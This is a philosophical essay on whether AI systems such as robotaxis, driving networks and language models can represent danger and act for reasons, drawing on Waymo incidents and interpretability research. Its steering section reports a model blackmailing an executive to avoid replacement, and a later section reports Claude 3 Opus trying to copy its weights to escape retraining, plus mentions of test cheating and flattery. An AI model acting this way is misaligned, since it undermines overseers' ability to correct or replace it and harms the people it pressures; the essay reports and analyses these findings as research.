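On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

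In May, seven Waymo cars had already driven between the cones into closed freeway lanes, and the company recalled its whole fleet to change the software. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes two possible explanations from the recall filing. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

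If the car didn't recognise the zone, its error came before any assessment of danger. A human driver who misses the signs in fog makes the same mistake, and we wouldn't conclude from it that she has no idea of danger. If the car recognised the zone but gave priority to something else, it may have represented the danger to the workers and given it too little weight, for example by treating braking in front of a lorry as the greater risk. A third possibility, which could look the same on video as the other two, is that the car recognised that the lane was closed but had no state representing that driving into it could hurt anybody.

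The incidents show that the cars could not be relied on to respond to a danger that most drivers would notice from several different cues. A passenger in one of the May incidents told CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, that there had been construction signs, lights and police, and that the car "sped up". If he was right, the problem was probably more than a single missed cue, although a frightened passenger's memory is less reliable than the car's own records. The problem also came back after Waymo changed the software, so the change may have dealt with particular arrangements of cones and signs without making the cars better at recognising closed lanes in general.

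Waymo's good safety record doesn't settle whether its cars represent danger. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives the company's figure of 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. A car could achieve much of that reduction by keeping its distance and never being drunk or tired, without representing anyone as being in danger. And a system that represents pedestrians as being in danger on city streets may fail to do so on a freeway, just as Hurley's animals may have reasons in one setting that they lack in another.

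Engineers could learn more by replaying an incident in a simulator and changing one thing at a time. They might remove only the cones in one run and only the workers in another. A car that slowed down only for the cones would be following a cue. If it slowed down for the workers even without cones, and slowed down less when a concrete barrier stood between them and the road, that would be much better evidence that it represented danger to them. The engineers could also check whether the car's internal states had distinguished the closed lane from an open one during the original incident. If so, it would be less likely that the car had simply failed to recognise the zone.

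### Fear patterns in a language model

The clearest evidence of an internal state that tracks danger comes from a language model. In a test by Sofroniew and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the stated dose of Tylenol increased, but the pattern may have represented only that someone in the conversation was likely to be afraid.

A second test, in which the user is cheerful, makes this less likely. He says he has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, has no pain left and would like help getting more. The larger dose is life-threatening, but he shows no sign of knowing it. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear difference between the two messages in the early layers. In later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message, the pattern for "terrified" was stronger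 for the larger dose. This difference appeared while the model was still processing the user's words, so they interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation rather than of the user's feelings.

The difference was especially clear just before the model's reply. The emotion patterns at that point also predict the emotional tone of what the model is about to write, so the "terrified" pattern may partly be preparation for sounding alarmed. But the two messages differed only in the dose, so some state in the model must distinguish a dangerous dose from a safe one, even if the fear pattern is only an effect of that state.

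#### Changing the pattern

Artificially strengthening or weakening the emotion patterns, which researchers call *steering*, changed the model's behaviour as well as its preferences among activities. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and discovered that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. It did so in 72 per cent when the researchers slightly strengthened the "desperate" pattern, and in none when they strengthened "calm" by the same amount.

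Weakening the "nervous" pattern, which is closer to fear, made the model blackmail more often and express fewer moral doubts about it. We would expect roughly the same of a person who no longer felt nervous about doing something risky. In a different test, of how the model responds to users who are wrong or who push back, strengthening the "afraid" pattern made its replies harsher.

These experiments show that the patterns influence the model's output rather than merely reflecting the text it reads. But the main steering tests concerned preferences, blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and flattery, not the Tylenol conversation, so they do not show that the fear pattern causes the model to warn the user about an overdose. To test that, researchers could weaken the pattern after the user reports taking 8,000 milligrams and see whether the warning disappears. They could also strengthen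 it after the user reports a safe dose and see whether the model treats the dose as dangerous or only writes in a more frightened style.

It would also help to find out what cancels the pattern. The user might add that he mistyped and meant 800 milligrams, or that the tablets were sugar pills from a drug trial. If both additions made the pattern fade, but an equally reassuring yet irrelevant one, such as that the tablets were on sale, did not, the pattern would depend on the danger and not just on the large number or the mood of the message.

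Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the model uses the same patterns for the user, for itself as the assistant and for characters in stories. It does have separate patterns for the emotions of the current speaker and of the other participant in the conversation, but each applies to a different participant when the speaker changes. An active "afraid" pattern therefore does not specify who is in danger. The model may well represent that elsewhere, since it can usually describe the overdose as a threat to the user.

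### Concepts with nothing at stake

Unlike the number in the crossing example, a language model can explain that an overdose of Tylenol damages the liver, identify whose liver is at risk and describe which treatment might prevent the damage. It can also apply the same idea of danger to medicines, cliffs and bank loans. On all but the most demanding views of concepts, this is good evidence that it has a concept of danger, which makes it a poor test of whether anything can represent danger without concepts. It is a good test of whether something can represent danger with nothing at stake, because it learned about danger largely from what people have written and has no body that an overdose or a fall could harm.

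A small network that has learned to cross a road or balance a pole has no words, and probably no concepts in any but the weakest sense. Nobody can ask it what it is avoiding, so the evidence has to come from its behaviour and internal states. But unlike a language model, it can't repeat what people have said about danger. If a network that had learned only from its own simulated collisions met most of the conditions for representing danger, it would be better evidence that danger can be represented without concepts than anything a language model could write.

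The models in Zhou's study fall between these two kinds of system. They could process the sentence in the question stating that the hazard depended on where the worker was standing, but they still classified most or all of the distant workers as unsafe. Skill with language therefore does not guarantee that a system will adjust its judgements to location. A mouse could never explain why it runs in the open but stays calm in its shelter, yet it does adjust its behaviour to where it is.

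Researchers could run a comparable test on a small network by training it to steer a simulated cart around people and moving machines, penalising it whenever the cart or a machine injures someone. In separate training, the network would learn that machines cannot pass through a certain kind of fence. The researchers would then show it, for the first time, a machine heading towards a person behind such a fence, and let it either drive on or stop to block the machine's path. If the network drove on, but stopped when the fence had a gap large enough for the machine, neither the person nor the machine alone could explain its behaviour. The researchers could then look for an internal state that changed with the gap, and alter that state to see whether the cart still stopped.

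## Whether AI systems can have reasons

Suppose the cart's network passed that test, and the researchers found an internal state that varied with the gap and controlled whether the cart stopped. That would be good evidence that the cart stops because somebody is in danger. It would not show that the danger is the cart's reason for stopping, since smoke also makes a smoke alarm sound, and nobody thinks the smoke is the alarm's reason for sounding.

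Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, points out that anyone who knows a robot's programming and surroundings can always find reasons *why* it behaves as it does. A further question is whether the robot also has motivating reasons, *for which* it acts. If a student misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping explains his absence but isn't his reason for missing the lecture. If he keeps oversleeping, though, that may be his reason for seeing his doctor.

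This distinction does not show that robots lack reasons, even if their programming and surroundings explain everything they do. A scientist who knew enough about the student's brain and surroundings could explain his visit to the doctor in the same way. If an action with a complete causal explanation could not also have a reason, neither students nor mice would act for reasons.

### Graff on motivating reasons

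In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025), Joris Graff gives a better argument that AI systems do not act for reasons. Graff discusses methods for understanding what a trained network has done. Such a method might show that a car's network braked mainly because of the part of the camera image that contained a child's legs. Some philosophers have defended saying, in such a case, that the child was the car's reason for braking.

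Graff tests the idea that AI systems can have reasons against two families of theories about motivating reasons. Causal and dispositional theories explain an agent's reasons by the states that produced the action or by the agent's tendencies. Graff finds it unclear how such states in an opaque network could give the network the *normative attitudes* that go with having a reason, such as taking the danger to count in favour of braking. On interpretative theories, giving an agent's reason means showing the action in a positive light from the agent's own perspective. Whoever gives the reason must be able to answer further questions about why the agent thought the action worth doing, which assumes that the agent has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff thinks networks do not meet this condition. In the doctoral dissertation *Decision-makers without Reasons* (March 2026), Graff likewise concludes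 that neither main account lets us attribute motivating reasons to AI systems.

Graff is right that a highlighted patch of an image is not a reason, just as a recording from a mouse's midbrain is not the mouse's reason for running. But a system may have reasons that our present methods don't reveal. On causal theories, the inference from "it is unclear how a system could have reasons" to "it cannot have them" is weak, because research on a network's internal states can make this clearer. If one state tracked the danger to the person and made the cart prefer any action that would remove the danger, that state would do much of what an attitude of favouring does. Graff could require an explicit thought that the danger favours stopping, but mice would presumably fail that requirement too.

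The interpretative theories can also partly accommodate the cart, because we can answer a series of "why" questions about what it did. It stopped because the fence had a gap, the gap mattered because the machine could have reached the person, and that mattered because the cart's goal is that nobody gets hurt. The answers end there, but a mouse's would end just as soon. It remains open whether a goal that engineers gave a system is a "concern" in Graff's sense, since the cart loses nothing when somebody gets hurt.

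*The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, defends the opposite view, that AI systems can have reasons. It starts from the premise that we use AI systems because they work well for us. In a talk listed in Utrecht University's *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), Eva Schmidt added that explaining a system's outputs by its practical reasons can accurately describe what drives them, rather than being a convenient fiction. Working well is not enough to show this, because smoke alarms also work well without having reasons. The supposed reason must actually drive the output, and showing that it does takes evidence from inside the system or from tests that separate the danger from its usual cues.

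### The argument from a shared form of life

Graff's dissertation also argues that AI systems lack *moral* reasons, because they do not share our "form of life", Ludwig Wittgenstein's phrase for the background of common responses and practices that lets people understand one another. Graff had already used this idea in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2024) to argue that networks cannot be fully competent in moral matters.

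1. A learner can continue any finite set of examples in indefinitely many ways. A network that learns not to drive at a child, a cyclist or a dog may have learned to avoid living things, or only to avoid things of a certain size that move. An explicit rule does not help, because the learner can also interpret the rule in many ways.
2. People nevertheless learn to go on in roughly the same way. They share natural responses, such as looking where a finger points, and an upbringing in which adults correct them with familiar examples, appeals to the imagination and a certain tone of voice.
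3. A network has neither our biology nor our upbringing. It learns from labels such as "wrong", or "wrong" to some degree, which do not indicate what was wrong.
4. We therefore have no good grounds for trusting a network to respond correctly in new situations, even if it has always done so before.

The argument describes a real problem. Image classifiers that correctly label a picture of a panda may call it a gibbon after a change that no person would notice. Zhou's vision-language models, which mostly reacted to a worker and an excavator appearing together, also generalized from their examples in a way that people would not.

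Its conclusion, however, is about what we can know. Graff accepts that a network could in principle learn to do the right thing often enough, but thinks it is hard to establish that one has. It would take another argument to show that a network that had learned this would still have no moral reasons.

The third step has also become less convincing when applied to language models. Graff wrote that when a network goes wrong, people cannot ask it to imagine the situation from somebody else's point of view and can only retrain it. People can now try to correct a language model by asking it to do this, though not a small driving network. The language model will usually reply sensibly and may change its answer. It may not have understood, and the change may not last beyond the conversation, but the exchange gives people more evidence than a test score does.

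Animals are a difficult case for the argument. Graff holds that moral sensitivity depends partly on shared biology and partly on shared upbringing. A mouse shares much of our biology but none of our upbringing, while a family dog shares some of both. In *Sorell vs Rowlands*, Rowlands thinks at least some animals can act on moral reasons. Graff's requirement makes this hard to accept for any animal that has not grown up among people.

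Even if Graff is right about morality, a network might still be able to respond to danger. The harm a falling beam does to a skull doesn't depend on a shared sense of humour or on what counts as a rebuke. Graff also allows that artificial systems may act acceptably in limited domains. A shared form of life matters more when something is a hazard only because of what people care about. A system that can predict that fire will burn paper may fail to predict that the owner of a box of old letters would want to save it first.

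### Whether optimisation excludes norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no amount of training could make a system built on optimisation responsive to norms. The argument mainly concerns language models trained on people's ratings of their answers. It depends on two conditions that a system must meet to respond to norms. The system must treat some limits as ones it may not cross, rather than just as penalties to weigh against benefits. It must also have a mechanism that stops it when such a limit is threatened, without first calculating whether stopping would be worthwhile.

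Sarma contrasts an autopilot with a human pilot. When the instruments contradict one another in a storm, the autopilot keeps looking for the best solution, while the pilot stops relying on them because it would be wrong to continue. Sarma thinks language models are like the autopilot because training combines truth, politeness, safety and everything else that people value into a single score, so any of them can be traded for any other. On Sarma's account, maximising an objective determines everything the system does, so it cannot have an alarm that is independent of that objective.

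This last claim is the weakest part of the argument. Training changes a network's connections to raise its score, but the finished model normally computes its answer from the question and those connections, without consulting the score. Training could have produced a rule that nothing overrides. Natural selection also works on something like a single scale, the number of surviving descendants, yet it produced people who regard some actions as out of the question. Sarma replies that people use optimisation without being wholly determined by it, but the dispute is about whether the same is true of a trained network.

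The alarm is not hard to build, either. Autopilots commonly disconnect when their airspeed readings disagree. Engineers could give a car an emergency brake that cuts off its planning system whenever something is too close, whatever that system has calculated. Sarma would probably say that such a brake responds to a distance and not to a norm. That is a fair reply, but it means that an alarm outside the optimisation isn't enough, and we still need to know what it takes to recognise a norm.

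Sarma also discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, it replied that they were. This is good evidence that the system did not check whether it had grounds for what it asserted, but it leaves open whether another system trained in a similar way could.

Sarma's first condition is in any case too strict for danger. A skater has a reason to turn back from thin ice, but she may have a better reason to go on if a child has fallen in. Most people also accept a small risk of injury to get to work. If responding to danger as a reason required treating it as a limit that may never be crossed, hardly anybody would do it, and neither would animals that stay and feed until a predator gets close. Yet a mouse that drops its food and bolts behaves much as the second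 condition requires. Sarma intends the conditions to apply to living things as well as machines and draws an absolute distinction between agents and instruments, so a mouse that failed either condition would be an instrument, like the autopilot.

### Whether AI systems are agents at all

Watkins, in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, describes a standard picture on which there are normative reasons only for agents. If that is right and a car is not an agent, a child in the road is not even a reason for the car to stop, though the child may be a reason for the engineers to make it stop.

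Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems are agents. A bacterium meets their standard for basic agency by continually adjusting to its surroundings to survive, so the standard does not require a mind like ours. They adopt three criteria from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who require an agent to interact with its surroundings, act without constant outside direction, and change its behaviour through experience. They accept that a self-driving car has a basic kind of autonomy that a remote-controlled car lacks, but they think the self-driving car's goals are only apparent, because it works within objectives that people programmed into it.

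The argument depends on distinguishing an agent's own objectives from those it was given, and it is hard to do this in a way that counts bacteria as having their own. Natural selection gave bacteria the aim of surviving, just as engineers gave the car the aim of avoiding collisions. If the difference is that a bacterium dies when it fails, this is the argument from natural ends, which supports at most the conclusion that the car has nothing of its own to lose. "Pre-programmed" is also misleading for learned systems, because engineers chose the simulated car's rewards but the car learned for itself to slow down beside parked vans.

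Formosa and colleagues add that language models do not learn from what happens to them once they are in use. This is a limitation, but it does not obviously prevent a system from acting for reasons. Some people with brain damage can hardly form new memories but still step back from the kerb because a bus is coming.

Formosa and colleagues require much more for full autonomy, including the ability to examine and change one's values. They compare today's systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, because training imposes values on the systems. This may be a good reason to deny that the systems govern themselves, but it has little to do with danger. Someone whose upbringing left her unable to question her values still has a reason to jump out of the way of a lorry, and acts on it. Formosa and colleagues also don't require full autonomy for purposeful behaviour, since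 they count a bear that steals food from campers as an agent. *Animal Agency* similarly suggests that animals obviously have agency unless one uses the word in an unusually inflated sense.

### Giving and asking for reasons

Robert Brandom, who develops Wilfrid Sellars's idea of the space of reasons, explains the meaning of a claim by its role in reasoning. Someone who says the ice is thin is committed to its being unsafe to cross, and must be ready to give reasons for the claim if asked. In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) argues that the complexity of an AI system's network doesn't keep it out of this space. The system can enter if it can take part in what Brandom treats as a game, in which speakers ask each other for reasons and give them.

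Language models seem to play this game fairly well. A model can warn a user about a dose of Tylenol, explain what that dose does to the liver, and withdraw the warning when the user says he mistyped the number. Brandom's own ideas support two objections to the view that this is enough for having reasons.

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that asserting something is an action only a moral agent can perform, because whoever asserts something has to answer for it. It concludes that machines cannot give or evaluate reasons, because they cannot be responsible for what they do. This argument seems to require too much responsibility. A five-year-old who says "Don't go in there, there are wasps" has given a good reason, although nobody would hold her morally responsible as they would an adult. She does have to be able to take the warning back when somebody shows her that the insects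 are hoverflies, and a language model can often do something similar.

*Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* raises the other objection, that language models only conform to regularities in how people reason, without responding to the norms behind them. This could well be true of a model that answers correctly only when a question is worded in a familiar way. If a model also corrected itself in unfamiliar cases, and for the right reasons, it would be harder to say how conforming to the regularities differed from responding to the norms.

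The main difficulty with action seems to be that a system may give an excellent reason that is not the one it acted on, and neither objection covers this. A talking car, for example, might explain its braking well even though its brakes responded to a crude cue. People also misreport their reasons, but researchers can sometimes change a machine's relevant internal state and see whether its behaviour changes too.

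Animals and driving networks cannot play the game. If playing it is necessary for having reasons, the view excludes them, as does McDowell's requirement that they be able to step back and reflect. If playing it is only sufficient, as Marchettoni's wording allows, they might have reasons in some other way.

### Accounts that cover systems without language

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) starts from much simpler definitions. Beliefs are representations of what things are like, and desires are representations of a state to be achieved, or rankings of such states. On these definitions, many AI systems plausibly have both, and which ones do is largely an empirical question. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly describes systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals. It notes that a system that learns from rewards may do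 this well in one narrow setting, while a language model, though general, may change its answer because of an irrelevant feature of the prompt.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) formally define intention in a way that relates an agent's intentions to the reasons for its choices. They use this definition to infer the intentions of language models and of systems that learn from rewards, so the definition doesn't depend on what a system can say about itself.

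In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer judge whether a system has an intelligent capacity by how it came to behave as it does. A dog can sit on command only because it has practised and responded to feedback, whereas a vase did nothing to become fragile. They argue that systems that learn from rewards can have capacities like the dog's, but systems that follow fixed logical rules cannot. On this view, the cart's network could have such a capacity and a thermostat could not. But practice can also produce bad habits, so the network's training doesn't show that it responds to danger rather than to a cue.

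#### Dung's dimensions of agency

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes five dimensions of agency instead of a single scale. A system can be high on one dimension and low on another.

| Dimension | What it involves | Examples with at least a minimal degree |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking some states and avoiding others | All living things, chess programs |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and learning about the world | All animals, game-playing systems that learn from rewards |
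| Efficacy | Affecting the world without somebody else's help | All animals, some robots |
| Planning | Doing one thing now because it helps to achieve another later | Scrub jays, systems that learn from rewards |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Humans, perhaps intelligent animals |

Dung and Butlin disagree about the last row, which is the most restrictive. Butlin argues that some systems that learn from rewards already act for reasons. Suppose one cart has learned only that stopping near a gap tends to turn out well. A second cart predicts that the machine will reach the person if the cart drives on, and that the cart's own body will block the machine if it stops. It compares the two outcomes and stops. Butlin's claim covers the second cart because that cart represents facts that count in favour of stopping, given its goals, and acts on them.

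Dung replies that this shows only an advanced form of goal-directedness. If that were enough for acting for reasons, the calculations a person's brain uses to control her arm might count too, even though she cannot reflect on or experience them. He thinks that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them are together sufficient for acting for reasons, but he leaves open whether both are necessary.

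His example is a better objection to calling those calculations *the person's* reasons than to Butlin's view of the cart. The calculations that steer her arm are largely cut off from what she believes and wants, whereas the second cart's prediction determines what the whole cart does. If the prediction also helped the cart to choose between stopping, sounding a horn and pushing a barrier into the gap, it would be cut off from little else in the cart. The cart might even meet Dung's condition on belief, which requires information that is separate from motivation, has some structure, combines with other information and changes with new evidence. Dung finds it conceivable that some present or near-future systems of this kind satisfy that condition. The cart, like most animals, would still fail the requirement of reflection.

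#### Reasons in current language models

Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that current language models already respond to reasons to some degree. She uses a weak standard from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which an agent needs a mechanism that would, in at least one possible situation, lead it to recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on that reason. Her main evidence is that developers tell models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these instructions often conflict. If a user asks for an opinion of a friend's mediocre novel, no fixed rule determines how much to say, so the model has to consider what honesty and kindness require in this case.

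Sekatskaya's more striking evidence concerns threats to the model itself. In experiments by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to copy its weights to another server after learning that Anthropic planned to retrain it in a way that conflicted with its values. It did so in 35 to 80 per cent of trials in one setting, but in only 0.5 per cent when it had no information about the new training. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned the risk that training would change its values. Sekatskaya also cites research in which news of an imminent shutdown produced internal states in Claude models that the researchers linked to "threat" and "survival".

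The difference between 0.5 per cent and at least 35 per cent is the right kind of evidence, because it resulted from information that would give the model a reason, if it has any. It is less clear that the model treated the training as dangerous *to itself*. Its training material contains many stories about machines that resist being switched off, and a model could continue such a story without having anything to protect. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could tell the model that a copy of its present connections was already safe elsewhere. A model that was protecting its values should then try to escape much less often, whereas one that was continuing a familiar story might keep trying.

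The weak standard is also easier to meet than it looks. It depends mostly on the word "recognise", since even a thermostat would act otherwise in some possible situation. Sekatskaya does not mean to include thermostats. She describes responding to reasons as thinking and planning explicitly in terms of them, and contrasts this with the rationality of animals, which have aims and try to achieve them. On this description, her argument covers neither mice nor the cart, although Fischer and Ravizza's condition, as she states it, doesn't mention explicit thought.

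### Is consciousness necessary?

Many philosophers would object to all these views because they think nothing can act for a reason without being conscious. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that even moral agency does not require consciousness in the sense of there being something it is like to be the agent, though the agent does need information that its memory and reasoning can use. Semler argues that each of the four abilities moral agency requires is possible without this kind of consciousness.

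- *Action* requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Somebody can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker in order to write on a whiteboard, without any particular feeling.
- *Moral concepts* such as pain have a side that one knows only by feeling it. But an agent that had never felt pain could still know that people want to avoid it, how it affects them, and that it is bad to cause it.
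- *Responding to moral reasons* has three parts: noticing what matters morally, recognising that it counts for or against an action, and changing one's decision accordingly.
- *Moral understanding* includes following explanations, giving them in one's own words and applying them to similar cases.

Semler illustrates the third ability with an example about danger. Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would injure nobody. He might notice the bystander without treating the injury as a reason. He recognises it as one if he counts it against taking the short way. This doesn't seem to require Aleks to feel anything, but Semler's explanation of what he must do is thin. Semler says that a piece of information becomes a reason for Aleks when it "features as a reason" in evaluating his options, which doesn't explain how a reason differs from any other input.

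Carissa Véliz has objected that an agent must feel the pull of moral reasons. Semler answers that people often do, but that they can also decide by following an argument that stirs no feeling in them, and that feelings sometimes mislead them. Ronald Arkin has suggested that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they do not feel fear. Semler's answer works against the claim that every response to a reason involves a feeling. It is less effective against the claim that only a being *capable* of feeling can respond to reasons, because a person who feels nothing about one argument still has feelings at other times.

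People born unable to feel pain are a closer comparison for danger. As children they often burn themselves or walk on broken bones, because they feel no pain that would make them stop in time. But they can learn that a stove is dangerous and keep away from it for that reason. Their case suggests that feeling pain makes it easier to respond to danger but isn't necessary for recognising it. They are still conscious and have other feelings about being injured, so their case does not show that an agent with no feelings could do the same.

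If Semler is right about moral reasons, a system without feelings could also treat danger to somebody else as a reason, since the bystander's injury is both a moral reason and a danger of this kind. The argument supports this conclusion less strongly for systems like the cart, because Semler's agent has beliefs and concepts that it can recombine and apply in sophisticated ways. Semler does not claim that any existing system has such beliefs and concepts.

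The argument is weakest when applied to danger to the system itself. An injury is bad for a person largely because of the pain it causes and what it prevents her from doing and enjoying. If an unconscious machine has no welfare, it has no reason of that kind to avoid a fall, even if it can predict the fall accurately. It may still have a reason to avoid falling if it would land on somebody.
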